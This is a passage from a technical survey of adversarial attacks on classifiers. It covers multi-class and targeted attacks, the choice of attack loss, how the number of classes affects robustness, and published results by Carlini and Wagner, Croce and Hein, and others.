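| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 7.01% | 0.19 points |
| Nearest neighbours after pruning the training data | 8.92% | 0.22 points |
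| Robust one-nearest-neighbour | 9.61% | 0.24 points |

All five methods did far better than a model that always predicts "benign", which would be wrong on 37% of cases at every budget. The gap between the first two is about half a case per test set of 114, though ALPHA did better at the larger budgets. The standard errors measure variation between splits of the same 569 cases, so they understate the uncertainty about new patients.

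These averages don't separate the two kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues' theory offers a way to look at distance more directly. They define $B_r$ as the probability that some change of size at most $r$ switches the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Let $\mathcal{E}_0$ be the model's ordinary error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, and $\mathcal{E}_r$ its error rate under attack minus the same benchmark. They prove that

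$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathcal{E}_0 + B_r) \le \mathcal{E}_r \le \mathcal{E}_0 + B_r.$$

An evaluator could estimate $B_r$ separately for benign and malignant cases to find out which lie closer to the boundary. Of the experiments on detectors and tumours described here, only Carlini and Farid's measured the distance in both directions.

### Would the attacker know the model?

Companies rarely publish their malware detectors, so an attacker may not have full knowledge of one. Biggio and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who had only 100 files and the detector's answers on them. The attacker trained a substitute model on this data, attacked the substitute, and evaded the real detector only slightly less often than with full knowledge. However, the attacker still knew the features and the type of model, and the 100 files came from the same collection as the test files.

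Carlini and Farid found that secrecy didn't protect the image detector they tested. They trained a simpler detector on two million images, and although it was clearly less accurate than the target, image changes computed on it lowered the target's AUROC to 0.22. They add that real forgers have easier options than a tiny, carefully computed change. If a website catches 90% of generated portraits, a forger who keeps uploading new ones needs ten tries on average to get one through. White-box tests therefore give attackers unrealistic knowledge of the detector while limiting their changes to the image more strictly than is realistic.

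Eddoubi and colleagues agree that full access is rare, and their results show that keeping a detector secret sometimes helps. Image changes computed on a single detector mostly fooled others with a similar architecture and left at least one of the other six almost unaffected. Changes computed on several detectors at once worked much more widely. At 16/255, images made to fool all seven lowered the AUROC of all five independently trained detectors, three of them by 20% to 25% and the other two from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34. Eddoubi and colleagues treat failure on these images as evidence that a detector isn't robust, but don't consider success enough to prove robustness.

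The airplane-and-frog experiment does not model a real attacker. Giving the attacker full knowledge is useful there because it tests both models hard, as long as the attack works equally well on each.

For the tumour data, the objection is stronger. Someone who can rewrite a patient's measurements could probably rewrite the diagnosis too, without knowing anything about the model. But the result is still useful as a limit on the harm from measurement errors. If every error in the ranks stays within the budget, the model can't do worse than its true worst-case error rate, and random errors should usually do less damage.

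## Untargeted attacks with three or more classes

With $K$ classes, the true class $y$ has a separate margin over each rival $k$, of which there are $K-1$:

$$m_k(x) = z_y(x) - z_k(x)$$

An untargeted attack has to make only one of these margins negative.

In a linear model, each margin is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, just like the score of a two-class model. The two-class formula therefore gives the distance to each rival's boundary, and the smallest untargeted change is the shortest of these distances:

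$$r(x) = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{m_k(x)}{\|\nabla m_k\|_*}$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this geometrically. The inputs that a linear model assigns to one class form a polyhedron with at most $K-1$ faces, and the attacker moves the input toward the nearest face.

The earlier two-feature example had a margin of 5, which a change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ turns into $5 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. Call the true class A and the other class B, and add a class C:

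| Rival | Margin of A over the rival | Distance in l2 | Distance in l-infinity | Distance in l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $5 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$ | 1 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| C | $2 + 4\delta_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The boundary with B has not moved, but the smallest untargeted l2 change has fallen from 1 to 0.5. That change, $(0, -0.5)$, reduces the margin over C to zero and leaves the margin over B at 3, so after any further step in the same direction the model predicts C.

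The nearest rival class can depend on the norm. If the margin over C were $3.6 + 4\delta_2$, the boundary with C would be 0.9 away in all three norms. C would then be nearest in l2 and l1, but B would be nearest in l-infinity.

Adding a class to a linear model can't move the nearest boundary further away if the old logits stay the same, because adding a distance to a list can't raise the list's minimum. In practice, developers retrain the model when they add a class, which changes the old logits too.

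### DeepFool with many classes

On a neural network, DeepFool applies this rule at every step. It computes each margin and its gradient at the current point $x^i$, and picks the rival with the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient norm:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_{k \neq y} \frac{m_k(x^i)}{\|\nabla m_k(x^i)\|_2}$$

It then takes the usual two-class step towards that rival's boundary. For l-infinity changes, the ratio uses the l1 norm of the gradient. The chosen rival may change between steps.

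The ratio matters because the rival class with the highest logit doesn't always have the nearest boundary. If we add a fourth class, D, with a margin of $1 + \delta_1$ to the linear example, D has the smallest logit gap, but its margin changes slowly, so its boundary is at a distance of 1. C has a gap of 2 but a distance of 0.5, so DeepFool correctly picks C.

When boundaries are curved, DeepFool's rule can pick the wrong class to target. For example, we can add a class C with a margin of $1.2 - x_2$ to the curved model from before, whose margin over B is $x_1^2 - x_2 + 0.75$. From an input at $(1.5, 0)$, the true distances are 1.41 to B and 1.2 to C, but DeepFool first estimates them as 0.95 and 1.2, so it targets B. The estimate for B remains smaller at every later step, and the attack ends with the same change as in the two-class case. That change has length 1.59, about a third more than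 the 1.2 needed to reach C.

### When a loss follows the wrong rival

In an earlier three-class example, an attack using the margin loss finds an error that perfectly maximising cross-entropy misses. An attack using cross-entropy can also find an error that one using the margin loss misses, because the margin loss depends only on the rival class with the highest logit at the current point.

In the linear example with B, C and D, an l2 budget of 0.6 is enough to reach C but not D. D has the highest logit of the three rivals, so an attack on the margin loss lowers only the first feature. When it has used the whole budget, the margin over D is 0.4 and the margin over C is still 2. C's logit stays below D's throughout, so the attack never switches to C and fails.

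Cross-entropy gives C some weight from the start. A first step that uses the whole budget reaches about $(-0.34, -0.50)$, where the margin over C is only 0.02. The next step makes that margin negative.

The margin loss can succeed from another starting point. At $(0, -0.3)$, the margin is 0.8 over C and 1 over D, so C is the leading rival and the attack moves in the right direction. Random restarts therefore have an extra use with many classes, because different starting points can have different leading rivals. On a neural network, the leading rival can also change during a run, and the attack then changes direction abruptly.

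The scale of the logits also matters, even without rounding. Multiplying every logit in the example by 10 leaves the model's predicted classes unchanged, but D's weight in the cross-entropy gradient becomes about 22,000 times C's. The cross-entropy attack then pushes almost entirely toward D and fails as the margin loss attack did.

Tests on real models confirm that no loss is always best. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on 19 CIFAR-10 models, using 100 steps of Auto-PGD and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Of three standard losses, the margin loss was strongest on 12 models, cross-entropy on 4 and the difference-of-logits ratio on 3.

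Schwinn and colleagues then designed a loss called Jitter, which rescales the logits to a fixed range and adds random noise to the resulting probabilities at each step, so that the attack tries more directions. Jitter beat all three standard losses on every model. Its lead over the best of them was at most one percentage point on 16 models, but 13.8 points on one. Part of the lead may come from tuning, since they used 100 images to choose the amount of noise separately for each model.

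### The cost of checking every boundary

PGD needs one backward pass per step regardless of the number of classes, because it computes the gradient of a single number, the loss. DeepFool and untargeted FAB need the gradient of every margin, which they compute from the gradients of all $K$ logits, so their work per step grows in proportion to $K$.

The gradients also take more memory as the number of classes grows. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image and 1,000 classes, they contain about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. For a CIFAR-10 image, they take about 0.12 megabytes. Croce and Hein therefore ran untargeted FAB on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

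An attacker can save computation by considering only the rivals with the highest logits, but this may leave out the nearest boundary. In the linear example, an attack that considered only the top rival would pick D and find an error at a distance of 1 instead of 0.5. An attacker can also attack one chosen rival per run, so that the computation per run does not depend on $K$.

### Most errors land in a few classes

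An untargeted attack may end in any wrong class, but on robust models it mostly ends in a few. Schwinn and colleagues recorded which labels their models gave after an Auto-PGD attack with the ratio loss, and averaged the counts over the models. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class:

| True class | Errors | Most common wrong label | Second most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 362 | Ship (162) | Bird (61) |
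| Car | 225 | Truck (135) | Ship (36) |
| Bird | 596 | Deer (184) | Frog (144) |
| Cat | 725 | Dog (243) | Frog (164) |
| Deer | 651 | Frog (200) | Bird (152) |
| Dog | 549 | Cat (243) | Frog (78) |
| Frog | 403 | Deer (160) | Cat (94) |
| Horse | 317 | Deer (107) | Dog (54) |
| Ship | 279 | Airplane (105) | Truck (52) |
| Truck | 295 | Car (126) | Ship (60) |

The two most common wrong labels account for 58% of all errors. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, any two would account for 22%. The counts cover the whole test set, so they include some images that the models got wrong even without an attack.

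In many of the common confusions, each class is mistaken for the other. Some pairs look alike, such as cats and dogs, while others tend to share a background, such as airplanes and ships. The number of nearby rival classes can therefore be much smaller than $K-1$.

The attack itself may also cause some of the concentration. On one model, the ratio loss failed completely on the car and truck classes and left accuracy at 51.29%. Jitter produced a wider range of wrong labels and lowered accuracy to 47.85%, so the ratio loss had missed errors in other directions.

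### Are models with more classes easier to fool?

The minimum over rivals suggests that more classes make a model easier to fool, and a theorem points the same way. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth process generates each input from a list of independent, normally distributed numbers. They then bound how robust any classifier of such inputs can be. If the $K$ classes are equally common, their bound implies that an attacker can flip at least half of the inputs by changing the underlying list by an l2 distance of at most

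$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2K}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right).$$

This is 0.67 for two classes, 0.36 for ten and 0.25 for a hundred. The theorem gives an upper bound on robustness, which falls as classes are added. A trained model may be far below this bound, so the theorem doesn't establish that real models get less robust with more classes. The paper notes that earlier bounds rose with the number of classes.

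*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) gives another reason to expect robustness to be harder with more classes. Its upper bound on error under attack includes a term proportional to the number of classes, so the guarantee needs more training data as the number of classes increases. This too is only a bound, so the actual error may not grow in the same way.

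Published results on different datasets can't settle the question, because the datasets differ in much more than their number of classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool's average change, as a share of the image's l2 norm, was 11% to 20% on MNIST, 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% to 0.3% on ImageNet. ImageNet has the most classes and the smallest changes, but the changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of at least three even though both datasets have ten classes.

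*From Attack to Defense* (2024) tested attacks that use only a model's outputs and found that, on datasets with more classes, some needed larger changes to the image and others needed smaller ones. SimBA needed larger changes on datasets with fewer classes. Two other attacks needed much smaller changes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which has more classes but also larger images.

**Adding classes from one dataset.** Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained networks on the first few classes of a dataset and then added the rest step by step. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ran several attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner. To keep ordinary mistakes out of the comparison, they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. Robustness clearly tended to fall as the number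 of classes rose, though they note that the trend was noisy.

Each added class also brought more training images, and the amount of training data affects robustness by itself. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues found that as the training set grew, ordinarily trained networks became less robust and then more robust. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) conclude from tests on CIFAR-10 and other datasets that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance.

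Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, controlled for the amount of training data. They trained nine MNIST classifiers, starting with the digits 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time. In one series, they used every available image of those digits. In the other, they kept the total at 10,000 images, split equally among the digits. Robustness fell in both series as digits were added.

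Fixing the total number of images still lets the number per digit drop, from 5,000 with two digits to 1,000 with ten. But in the series that used all the images, the number per digit stayed roughly constant, and robustness still fell. So neither a larger total nor fewer images per digit can explain both results.

Two weaknesses remain. Li, Fan and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack, because a strong one might have hidden the differences. They also added the digits in a single order, starting with 0 and 1, which look very different. Robustness might have fallen because later digits resemble earlier ones, as 9 resembles 4, rather than because there were more classes.

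**Keeping the question the same.** A model with fewer classes also has an easier task. If it knows only 0 and 1, it can't mistake a 4 for a 9, so the test counts fewer kinds of error. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, designed an experiment to remove this advantage. They trained every model on all the CIFAR-10 classes and changed only the labels:

- The two-label model learned one class, such as dog, and put the other nine under "other".
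- The three-label model learned dog and cat and put the other eight under "other".
- They continued in this way up to a model with all ten labels.

Qian and colleagues then tested every model on the same two-class task, deciding whether an image shows a dog. An attack succeeded if it changed a dog's label to anything else, or changed another image's label to dog. Changing a cat's label to truck didn't count. All the models were ResNet-18s adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 0.5. The experiment was repeated with 20 random orders of the classes, so the result didn't depend on one easy pair.

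The models with two or four labels were clearly more robust than those with six or ten, which differed little from each other. Poor attacks on the many-label models can't explain this, because any errors the attacks missed would have made those models look more robust.

This is the best evidence that extra labels can do harm, since both the training images and the test question stayed the same. But it doesn't separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of harder training. The ten-label model had to learn to resist changes that the test ignored, such as cat to truck, while the two-label model trained only on the distinction the test measured. Even so, a developer who uses adversarial training and only needs to detect dogs may do better to train on two labels than to train on ten and merge them afterwards.

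The proportions of the two classes could also matter. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, a model that always answered "other" would have a robust accuracy of 90%. Qian and colleagues plot a single combined accuracy, which doesn't show whether the two-label models did better partly because they tended to answer "other".

Qian and colleagues also tried to use the advantage of two-class models on the ten-class task, by training one for each class and taking the class with the highest score as the answer. With ResNet-18 and 20 steps of PGD, the combined model had a robust accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 61.5% for a single ten-class model, but accuracy without an attack fell from 89.0% to 86.9%. With a smaller network, robust accuracy rose more, from 47.4% to 55.4%. They designed three attacks for the combined model and reported the result of the strongest, but a better attack could still erase the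 two-point gain with ResNet-18.

**Newer evidence for more labels.** In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for ordinary training. They studied two-class data in which each class consists of several clusters, much as "animal" covers cats, dogs and frogs. The data has $k$ clusters in total, with centres at right angles to one another and at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, where $d$ is the number of features.

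They prove that a small ReLU network trained on the two labels learns averages of the cluster centres instead of learning each cluster separately. A linear model shows why averaging is a weakness. Let its weights be the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. The weights have an l2 norm of $\sqrt{kd}$, and an input at a positive centre has a score of $d$, so its distance to the boundary is

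$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

Two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be $\sqrt{d/2}$ from each. With 1,000 features and ten clusters, that distance is about 22, compared with 10 for the averaged weights. Averaging helps the attacker because one change can push against all the clusters' features at once.

Li, Pan and colleagues prove that a network trained with a separate label for each cluster learns the clusters individually. Merging its predictions back into two classes gives a robust distance proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, the best possible up to a constant. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the ten original labels were also more robust on a two-class test than networks trained on two labels.

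*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) also found that an ordinary ReLU network became more vulnerable to l2 attacks when the data contained more hidden subclasses. A network with a modified version of the ReLU remained robust, so the weakness doesn't come from the data alone. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes earlier work that attributes poorer internal features in networks to coarse labels, such as one label for all breeds of dog.

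The type of training may explain the disagreement with Qian and colleagues. Adversarial training already penalises a network for relying on fragile averages, so extra labels may do little except make the task harder. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so extra labels may make the network learn separate features. Testing this would require varying the number of labels under both kinds of training with everything else fixed, which no experiment described here does.

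The amount of training data could also change the answer. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compared training on two broad classes with training on their eight subclasses, and measured accuracy on the two-class task without an attack. The finer labels helped only when the training set was small, and they worked better with larger networks than smaller ones. If robustness behaves similarly, a result from one dataset and one network size may not hold for others.

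*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) argues that with many classes, an input's internal features are nearly at right angles to the output-layer weights of most unrelated classes, so small changes to those features can shift many logits at once. Its alternative output layer, which compares distances instead of weighted sums, made every model tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet more robust. These results support the new layer, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of classes, which again varied along with the dataset.

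## Forcing a chosen label among many

With three or more classes, an attacker who wants a particular label $t$ has to give it a higher logit than every other class, not just the true one:

$$z_t(x+\delta) > z_i(x+\delta) \quad \text{for every } i \neq t$$

With $K$ classes, the attacker must meet $K-1$ conditions at once. With two classes, the only condition is a negative margin, which any error requires.

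In a linear model, each condition holds on one side of a plane, and the model answers $t$ only where all of them hold. The attacker looks for the nearest point of that region. If $w_i$ are the weights of class $i$, the l2 problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_i - w_t)\cdot\delta \;\le\; z_t(x) - z_i(x) \quad \text{for every } i \neq t.$$

This is a quadratic programme, the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear conditions. Standard solvers find the exact answer, but there is no short formula for it, because the planes that determine it differ from input to input. Limits on the features only add more linear conditions. For l-infinity and l1 changes, the problem becomes a linear programme.

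In the earlier three-class example, A's margin is $5 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$ over B and $2 + 4\delta_2$ over C. The A–B boundary is at an l2 distance of 1, and the nearest point on it is $(-0.6, -0.8)$. But C's logit is 1.2 higher than the other two there, so the model predicts C. B's logit is at least as high as C's only when $\delta_1$ is −1 or lower. The smallest change that makes B's logit at least as high as both A's and C's is $(-1, -0.5)$, where all three classes tie. Lowering the first feature slightly more makes the model predict B.

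| Norm | Distance to the A–B boundary | Smallest change that forces B |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | 1.118 |
| l-infinity | 0.71 | 1 |
| l1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Forcing C takes an l2 change of 0.5, which is also the smallest change that causes any error. Every error gives some wrong label, so the smallest untargeted change always equals the smallest of the $K-1$ targeted ones.

Some labels can't be forced. Suppose the model also has a class E whose logit is always the average of A's and C's, minus 0.1. E ties with A at an l2 distance of 0.55, but either A or C always scores higher than E, so the model never predicts E. A targeted attack toward E would have a 0% success rate at any budget, but that rate wouldn't measure the model's robustness.

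### Losses for a chosen label

A common targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target, $L_t = -\ln p_t$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_t = \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,\nabla(z_i - z_t),$$

so each step pushes the target's logit up against every other class, in proportion to that class's current probability. The table follows such an attack on the example, with B as the target, an l2 budget of 1.2 and steps of 0.5:

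| Step | Change so far | A's lead over B | C's lead over B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | A |
| 1 | (−0.32, −0.38) | 2.50 | 2.03 | A |
| 2 | (−0.71, −0.70) | 0.08 | 0.87 | C |
| 3 | (−0.96, −0.73) | −0.77 | 0.13 | C |
| 4 | (−1.01, −0.64) | −0.61 | −0.04 | B |

An untargeted attack could have stopped at step 2, but the targeted attack must continue. It changes direction because C is now the main obstacle.

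Minimizing cross-entropy for the target label maximizes its probability, which isn't exactly the same as making it the most probable label. A probability above 50% guarantees success, but with ten classes barely more than 10% can be enough, and 47.5% can fail if one other class has nearly all the rest. The attack may therefore fail at the input where the target's probability is highest, even if it would succeed at another input within the budget.

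The targeted Carlini–Wagner margin avoids this mismatch:

$$\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t$$

This loss is negative exactly when the target class has the highest logit. Its gradient involves only the target and whichever other class currently has the highest logit. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, show how this can make an attack fail. They used Auto-PGD with this loss to push a CIFAR-10 image towards class 7, but classes 8 and 9 took turns having the highest logit because pushing one down let the other rise.

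They found that 226 of 512 images on one robust model, and 265 on another, had some budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times.

Their remedy, the minimal-difference loss, adds up the leads of all the classes that are ahead of the target:

$$\sum_{i \neq t} \max(z_i - z_t,\; 0)$$

The loss also includes a tiny constant in each difference to handle exact ties. The attack lowers the score of every class ahead of the chosen label and ignores those already behind it. With two classes the sum has only one term, so the loss gives the same direction as the ordinary margin until the label flips.

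Auto-PGD found on average 0.6% to 4.5% more targeted errors with this loss than with the best of three older losses, depending on the model. The tests used seven robust CIFAR-10 models and an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The percentages are relative increases in the number of targeted errors, not percentage points.

### Replacing projection with a penalty

PGD and Auto-PGD bring the input back inside the budget after every step. The loss takes no account of this, so the projection can undo part of what the step achieved. Lin and colleagues therefore designed constrained gradient descent (CGD), which may leave the budget during the search but pays a penalty for doing so. If $o_j$ is the distance by which feature $j$ is outside its allowed range, CGD minimises

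$$w\,L_{\text{MD}} + (1-w)\sum_j o_j^2,$$

where $L_{\text{MD}}$ is the minimal-difference loss and $w$ sets the balance. With a budget of 0.03, for example, a pixel that has moved by 0.05 has an overrun of 0.02.

The attack starts from a random point and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that favours the target. It then uses Adam, which, unlike a sign step, takes the size of each gradient entry into account. A second, looser limit surrounds the budget and tightens every 15 steps. Whenever the search crosses this limit, the attack halves $w$ so that returning to the budget matters more. At each step, the attack also rounds a copy of the image to valid pixel values, clips it to the budget and tests it on the model, and only these copies can count as successes.

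At the 16/255 budget, CGD beat Auto-PGD with the minimal-difference loss in 139 of 140 sets of 10,000 attempts on CIFAR-10. The improvement was small and statistically significant in only 11 of the 16 combinations of dataset, model and budget that Lin and colleagues tested, while the gain over the older losses was significant in all 16. On ImageNet, CGD found 11.0% more targeted errors than Auto-PGD with the Carlini–Wagner margin at a budget of 4/255, and 13.6% more at 8/255. CGD also took 11% to 19% less time for the same 100 steps.

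Part of the advantage may come from tuning. Lin and colleagues searched for the best starting limit for each model, which ranged from 1.5 to 8 times the budget, but they did not tune Auto-PGD this way.

The penalty doesn't depend on the number of classes, so an evaluator could also use it on a two-class model. On CIFAR-10, an untargeted version of CGD, which uses the ordinary margin, beat the next best attack in 28 of 35 sets of attempts at a budget of 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and all 35 at 16/255. The average gains were 0.3% to 2%.

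### Solving for the nearest point of the target region

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025) return to the quadratic programme in *JMA*. Their attack replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current input and finds the smallest change that produces the target label in that approximation.

The approximation uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the model's outputs. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the outputs by $d$. The smallest input change that does this is $J^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}d$, and its squared length is

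$$d^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}d.$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift in the outputs by how much the input has to change to produce it. Two output shifts of the same size can require very different amounts of input change. The attack looks for the shift into the target's region that requires the smallest input change.

Tondi and colleagues simplify this search by solving an equivalent problem with one non-negative weight $\lambda_i$ per rival of the target. The change to the input is then

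$$\delta = -\sum_{i \neq t} \lambda_i\,\nabla(z_i - z_t).$$

The three losses above also give directions of this form, with different weights. For the example, with B as the target, the weights at the original input are:

| Method | Weight on A | Weight on C | Model's answer after one step of length 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the target | 0.876 | 0.118 | C |
| Carlini–Wagner margin | 1 | 0 | C |
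| Minimal-difference loss | 1 | 1 | B |
| JMA | 0.125 | 0.208 | B |

JMA's weights give the exact answer, $(-1, -0.5)$, before any scaling. JMA weights C more heavily than A, although A has the higher logit, because a change that raises B's logit above C's also closes most of the gap between B and A.

On a real network, the linear approximation may be wrong at the distance required. If the computed change doesn't force the target label, JMA takes a small step in that direction and computes a new Jacobian. If the change does force the target label, JMA searches the line back to the original input for a smaller change. JMA computes the change without accounting for the valid pixel range and clips the pixels afterwards, so the result may not be the smallest valid change even when the model is linear.

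On ordinary classifiers, JMA's advantage is mainly speed. On German traffic signs, it succeeded more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack and took only 2.45 seconds per image in its best setting, but it made larger changes to the images. Tondi and colleagues explain that JMA tends to alter all the outputs, while the Carlini–Wagner attack concentrates on raising the target class's output, which works well when each class has its own output.

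The difference is much greater when a class doesn't have its own output. Some models give each class a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, and predict the class whose codeword best matches the outputs. To force a label, an attack must then change many outputs together. On a traffic-sign classifier of this kind, JMA reached the target for 98% of images, averaging about 29 iterations. An attack designed for such codes reached 93% but needed more than 1,000 iterations, and the Carlini–Wagner attack reached about 30% with changes of similar size.

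### Several yes-or-no labels at once

A model can also assign several yes-or-no labels to one image, such as whether it shows a car, a dog or a person. With $k$ labels there are $2^k$ possible outputs. One label gives an ordinary two-class model, with one wrong output. Two labels give an attacker three wrong outputs to choose from, and 20 give more than a million.

An untargeted attacker has to flip only one label, so the smallest change is the shortest of $k$ two-class distances. A targeted attacker has to make every label match the chosen combination, which includes keeping some labels as they are.

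Comparing the target with every other combination of labels would take $2^k - 1$ conditions. But the model applies a separate threshold to each label, so Tondi and colleagues need only $k$ conditions, each requiring one label to fall on the correct side of its threshold for the target. For 20 labels, this replaces about a million conditions with 20.

They tested JMA on photographs with 20 possible labels, using 200 images and a network called InceptionV3. When they took the target combinations from the training data, the attack had to flip 2.1 labels on average. Both JMA and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack for several labels always succeeded, but JMA was about 64 times faster. Random combinations were harder:

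| Labels to flip | JMA's success rate | Carlini–Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 95% | About 5 points lower |
| 10 of 20 | Nearly 90% | About 16 points lower |
| 20 of 20 | 26% | 0% |

An attempt counted as successful only if all 20 labels matched. In the last row, JMA still flipped 68% of the labels on average. The results also depend on the network, since JMA always succeeded at flipping 10 labels on three others trained on the same photographs.

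An attacker might instead want to flip as many labels as possible, without caring which. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel found that attacking every label at once wastes a small budget. In one example with 80 labels, such an attack left 14 of them with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of flipping. Concentrating on a subset of labels that were easy to flip together produced up to 131% more flips within the same budget. Van Thiel also designed a loss that prioritizes labels the attack is likely to flip, which produced up to 61% more flips.

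### Which attack is stronger?

A targeted attack has the harder goal, yet researchers disagree about which kind of attack is stronger. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner called untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and left them out. They chose their targets in three ways:

- In the average case, they picked a wrong label at random.
- In the best case, they attacked every wrong label and reported the easiest.
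- In the worst case, they attacked every wrong label and reported the hardest.

In the three-class example, the smallest l2 change is 0.5 in the best case, 0.81 on average and 1.118 in the worst case. Targeting each wrong label in turn and keeping the smallest change gives the best case, which amounts to an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner regarded the usual untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for this procedure.

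Their attacks produced the target label every time, on both ordinary and distilled networks. On ImageNet, they approximated the best and worst cases by trying 100 random targets per image. A sample of that size has about a 10% chance of including the easiest of the 999 wrong labels, and the same chance of including the hardest, so the true best case was probably easier than they measured, and the true worst case harder.

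*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* reports the opposite, that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones. On a CIFAR-10 model with 84.3% accuracy, PGD lowered accuracy to 10.9% when any wrong label counted as success, but only to 44.9% when it targeted one random label. The paper also cites a 2018 report by Kurakin and colleagues that found the same result.

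The two sides mean different things by "stronger". Carlini and Wagner call a method stronger if it can reach any chosen label. The PGD result compares how much damage two attacks do at the same budget, and by that measure an attacker who accepts only one wrong label can't do better than one who accepts them all. In the three-class example with an l2 budget of 1, the attacker can reach C but not B, so the best possible attack on a randomly chosen target label succeeds half the time. An untargeted attack can always succeed, and so can an attacker who tries both targets.

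Some of the evidence against targeted attacks is also doubtful. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the targeted l2 Carlini–Wagner attack lowered accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.0%, and the version that requires a confident error raised it to 85.7%. These results are hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's report that their attack succeeded on every image. The attack may have been poorly configured, so these two figures are weak evidence of how hard it is to force a chosen label.

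In practice, running several targeted attacks is often the best way to look for any error. Croce and Hein compared both versions of two attacks, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss and FAB. The untargeted versions had five random starts, and the targeted versions had one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits:

| Attack | Targeted version stronger on CIFAR and ImageNet | Targeted version stronger on MNIST |
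|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 35 of 36 models | 2 of 9 models |
| FAB | 29 of 32 models | 1 of 9 models |

For Auto-PGD on CIFAR and ImageNet, the targeted runs typically lowered robust accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 model, where robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.

Targeted runs help because an untargeted loss can keep pushing the input toward one incorrect class when another is easier to reach, as the margin loss did in the earlier example with class D. A run targeting C would have found the error immediately. An untargeted test also counts a targeted run as a success if the input ends up in a different incorrect class, so a run that misses its target can still reveal an error.

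The comparison was uneven because nine runs use almost twice as many steps as five. But targeted FAB also had the extra steps, and it typically gained only about 0.3 points. Untargeted FAB already checks every boundary at each step, so separate targets help it less. This suggests that Auto-PGD's improvement comes more from the choice of direction than from the extra runs.

The MNIST results show that separate targets don't always help. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted versions for AutoAttack, partly because Square Attack was stronger than either on MNIST. They kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted, since that version worked best on randomised defences.

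### Choosing which labels to try

With 1,000 classes, nine targeted runs leave 990 wrong labels untried. AutoAttack picks the nine with the highest logits, which may not have the nearest boundaries. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, instead rank the labels by DeepFool's ratio of logit gap to gradient norm, which estimates the distance to each boundary. MALT computes this ratio once, at the original input, whereas DeepFool recomputes it at every step. A label with a logit gap of 5 and a gradient norm of 5 has an estimated distance of 1, while one with a gap of 6 and a gradient norm of 10 has an estimated distance of 0.6, despite its lower logit.

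MALT calculates the ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD on the nine with the smallest ratios. On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack failed, the labels that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack's targeted runs never tried them.

The ratio works better for finding an error than for predicting how hard a label is to force. In the three-class example, it gives the right distance for C but gives 1 for B, where the actual distance is 1.118. It would also rank the impossible class E ahead of B. An attack aimed at E could still end in C, which counts as a success in an untargeted test.

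On nine robust models, MALT found slightly more errors than AutoAttack on eight and the same number on the other:

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in robust accuracy | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 points | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 points | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

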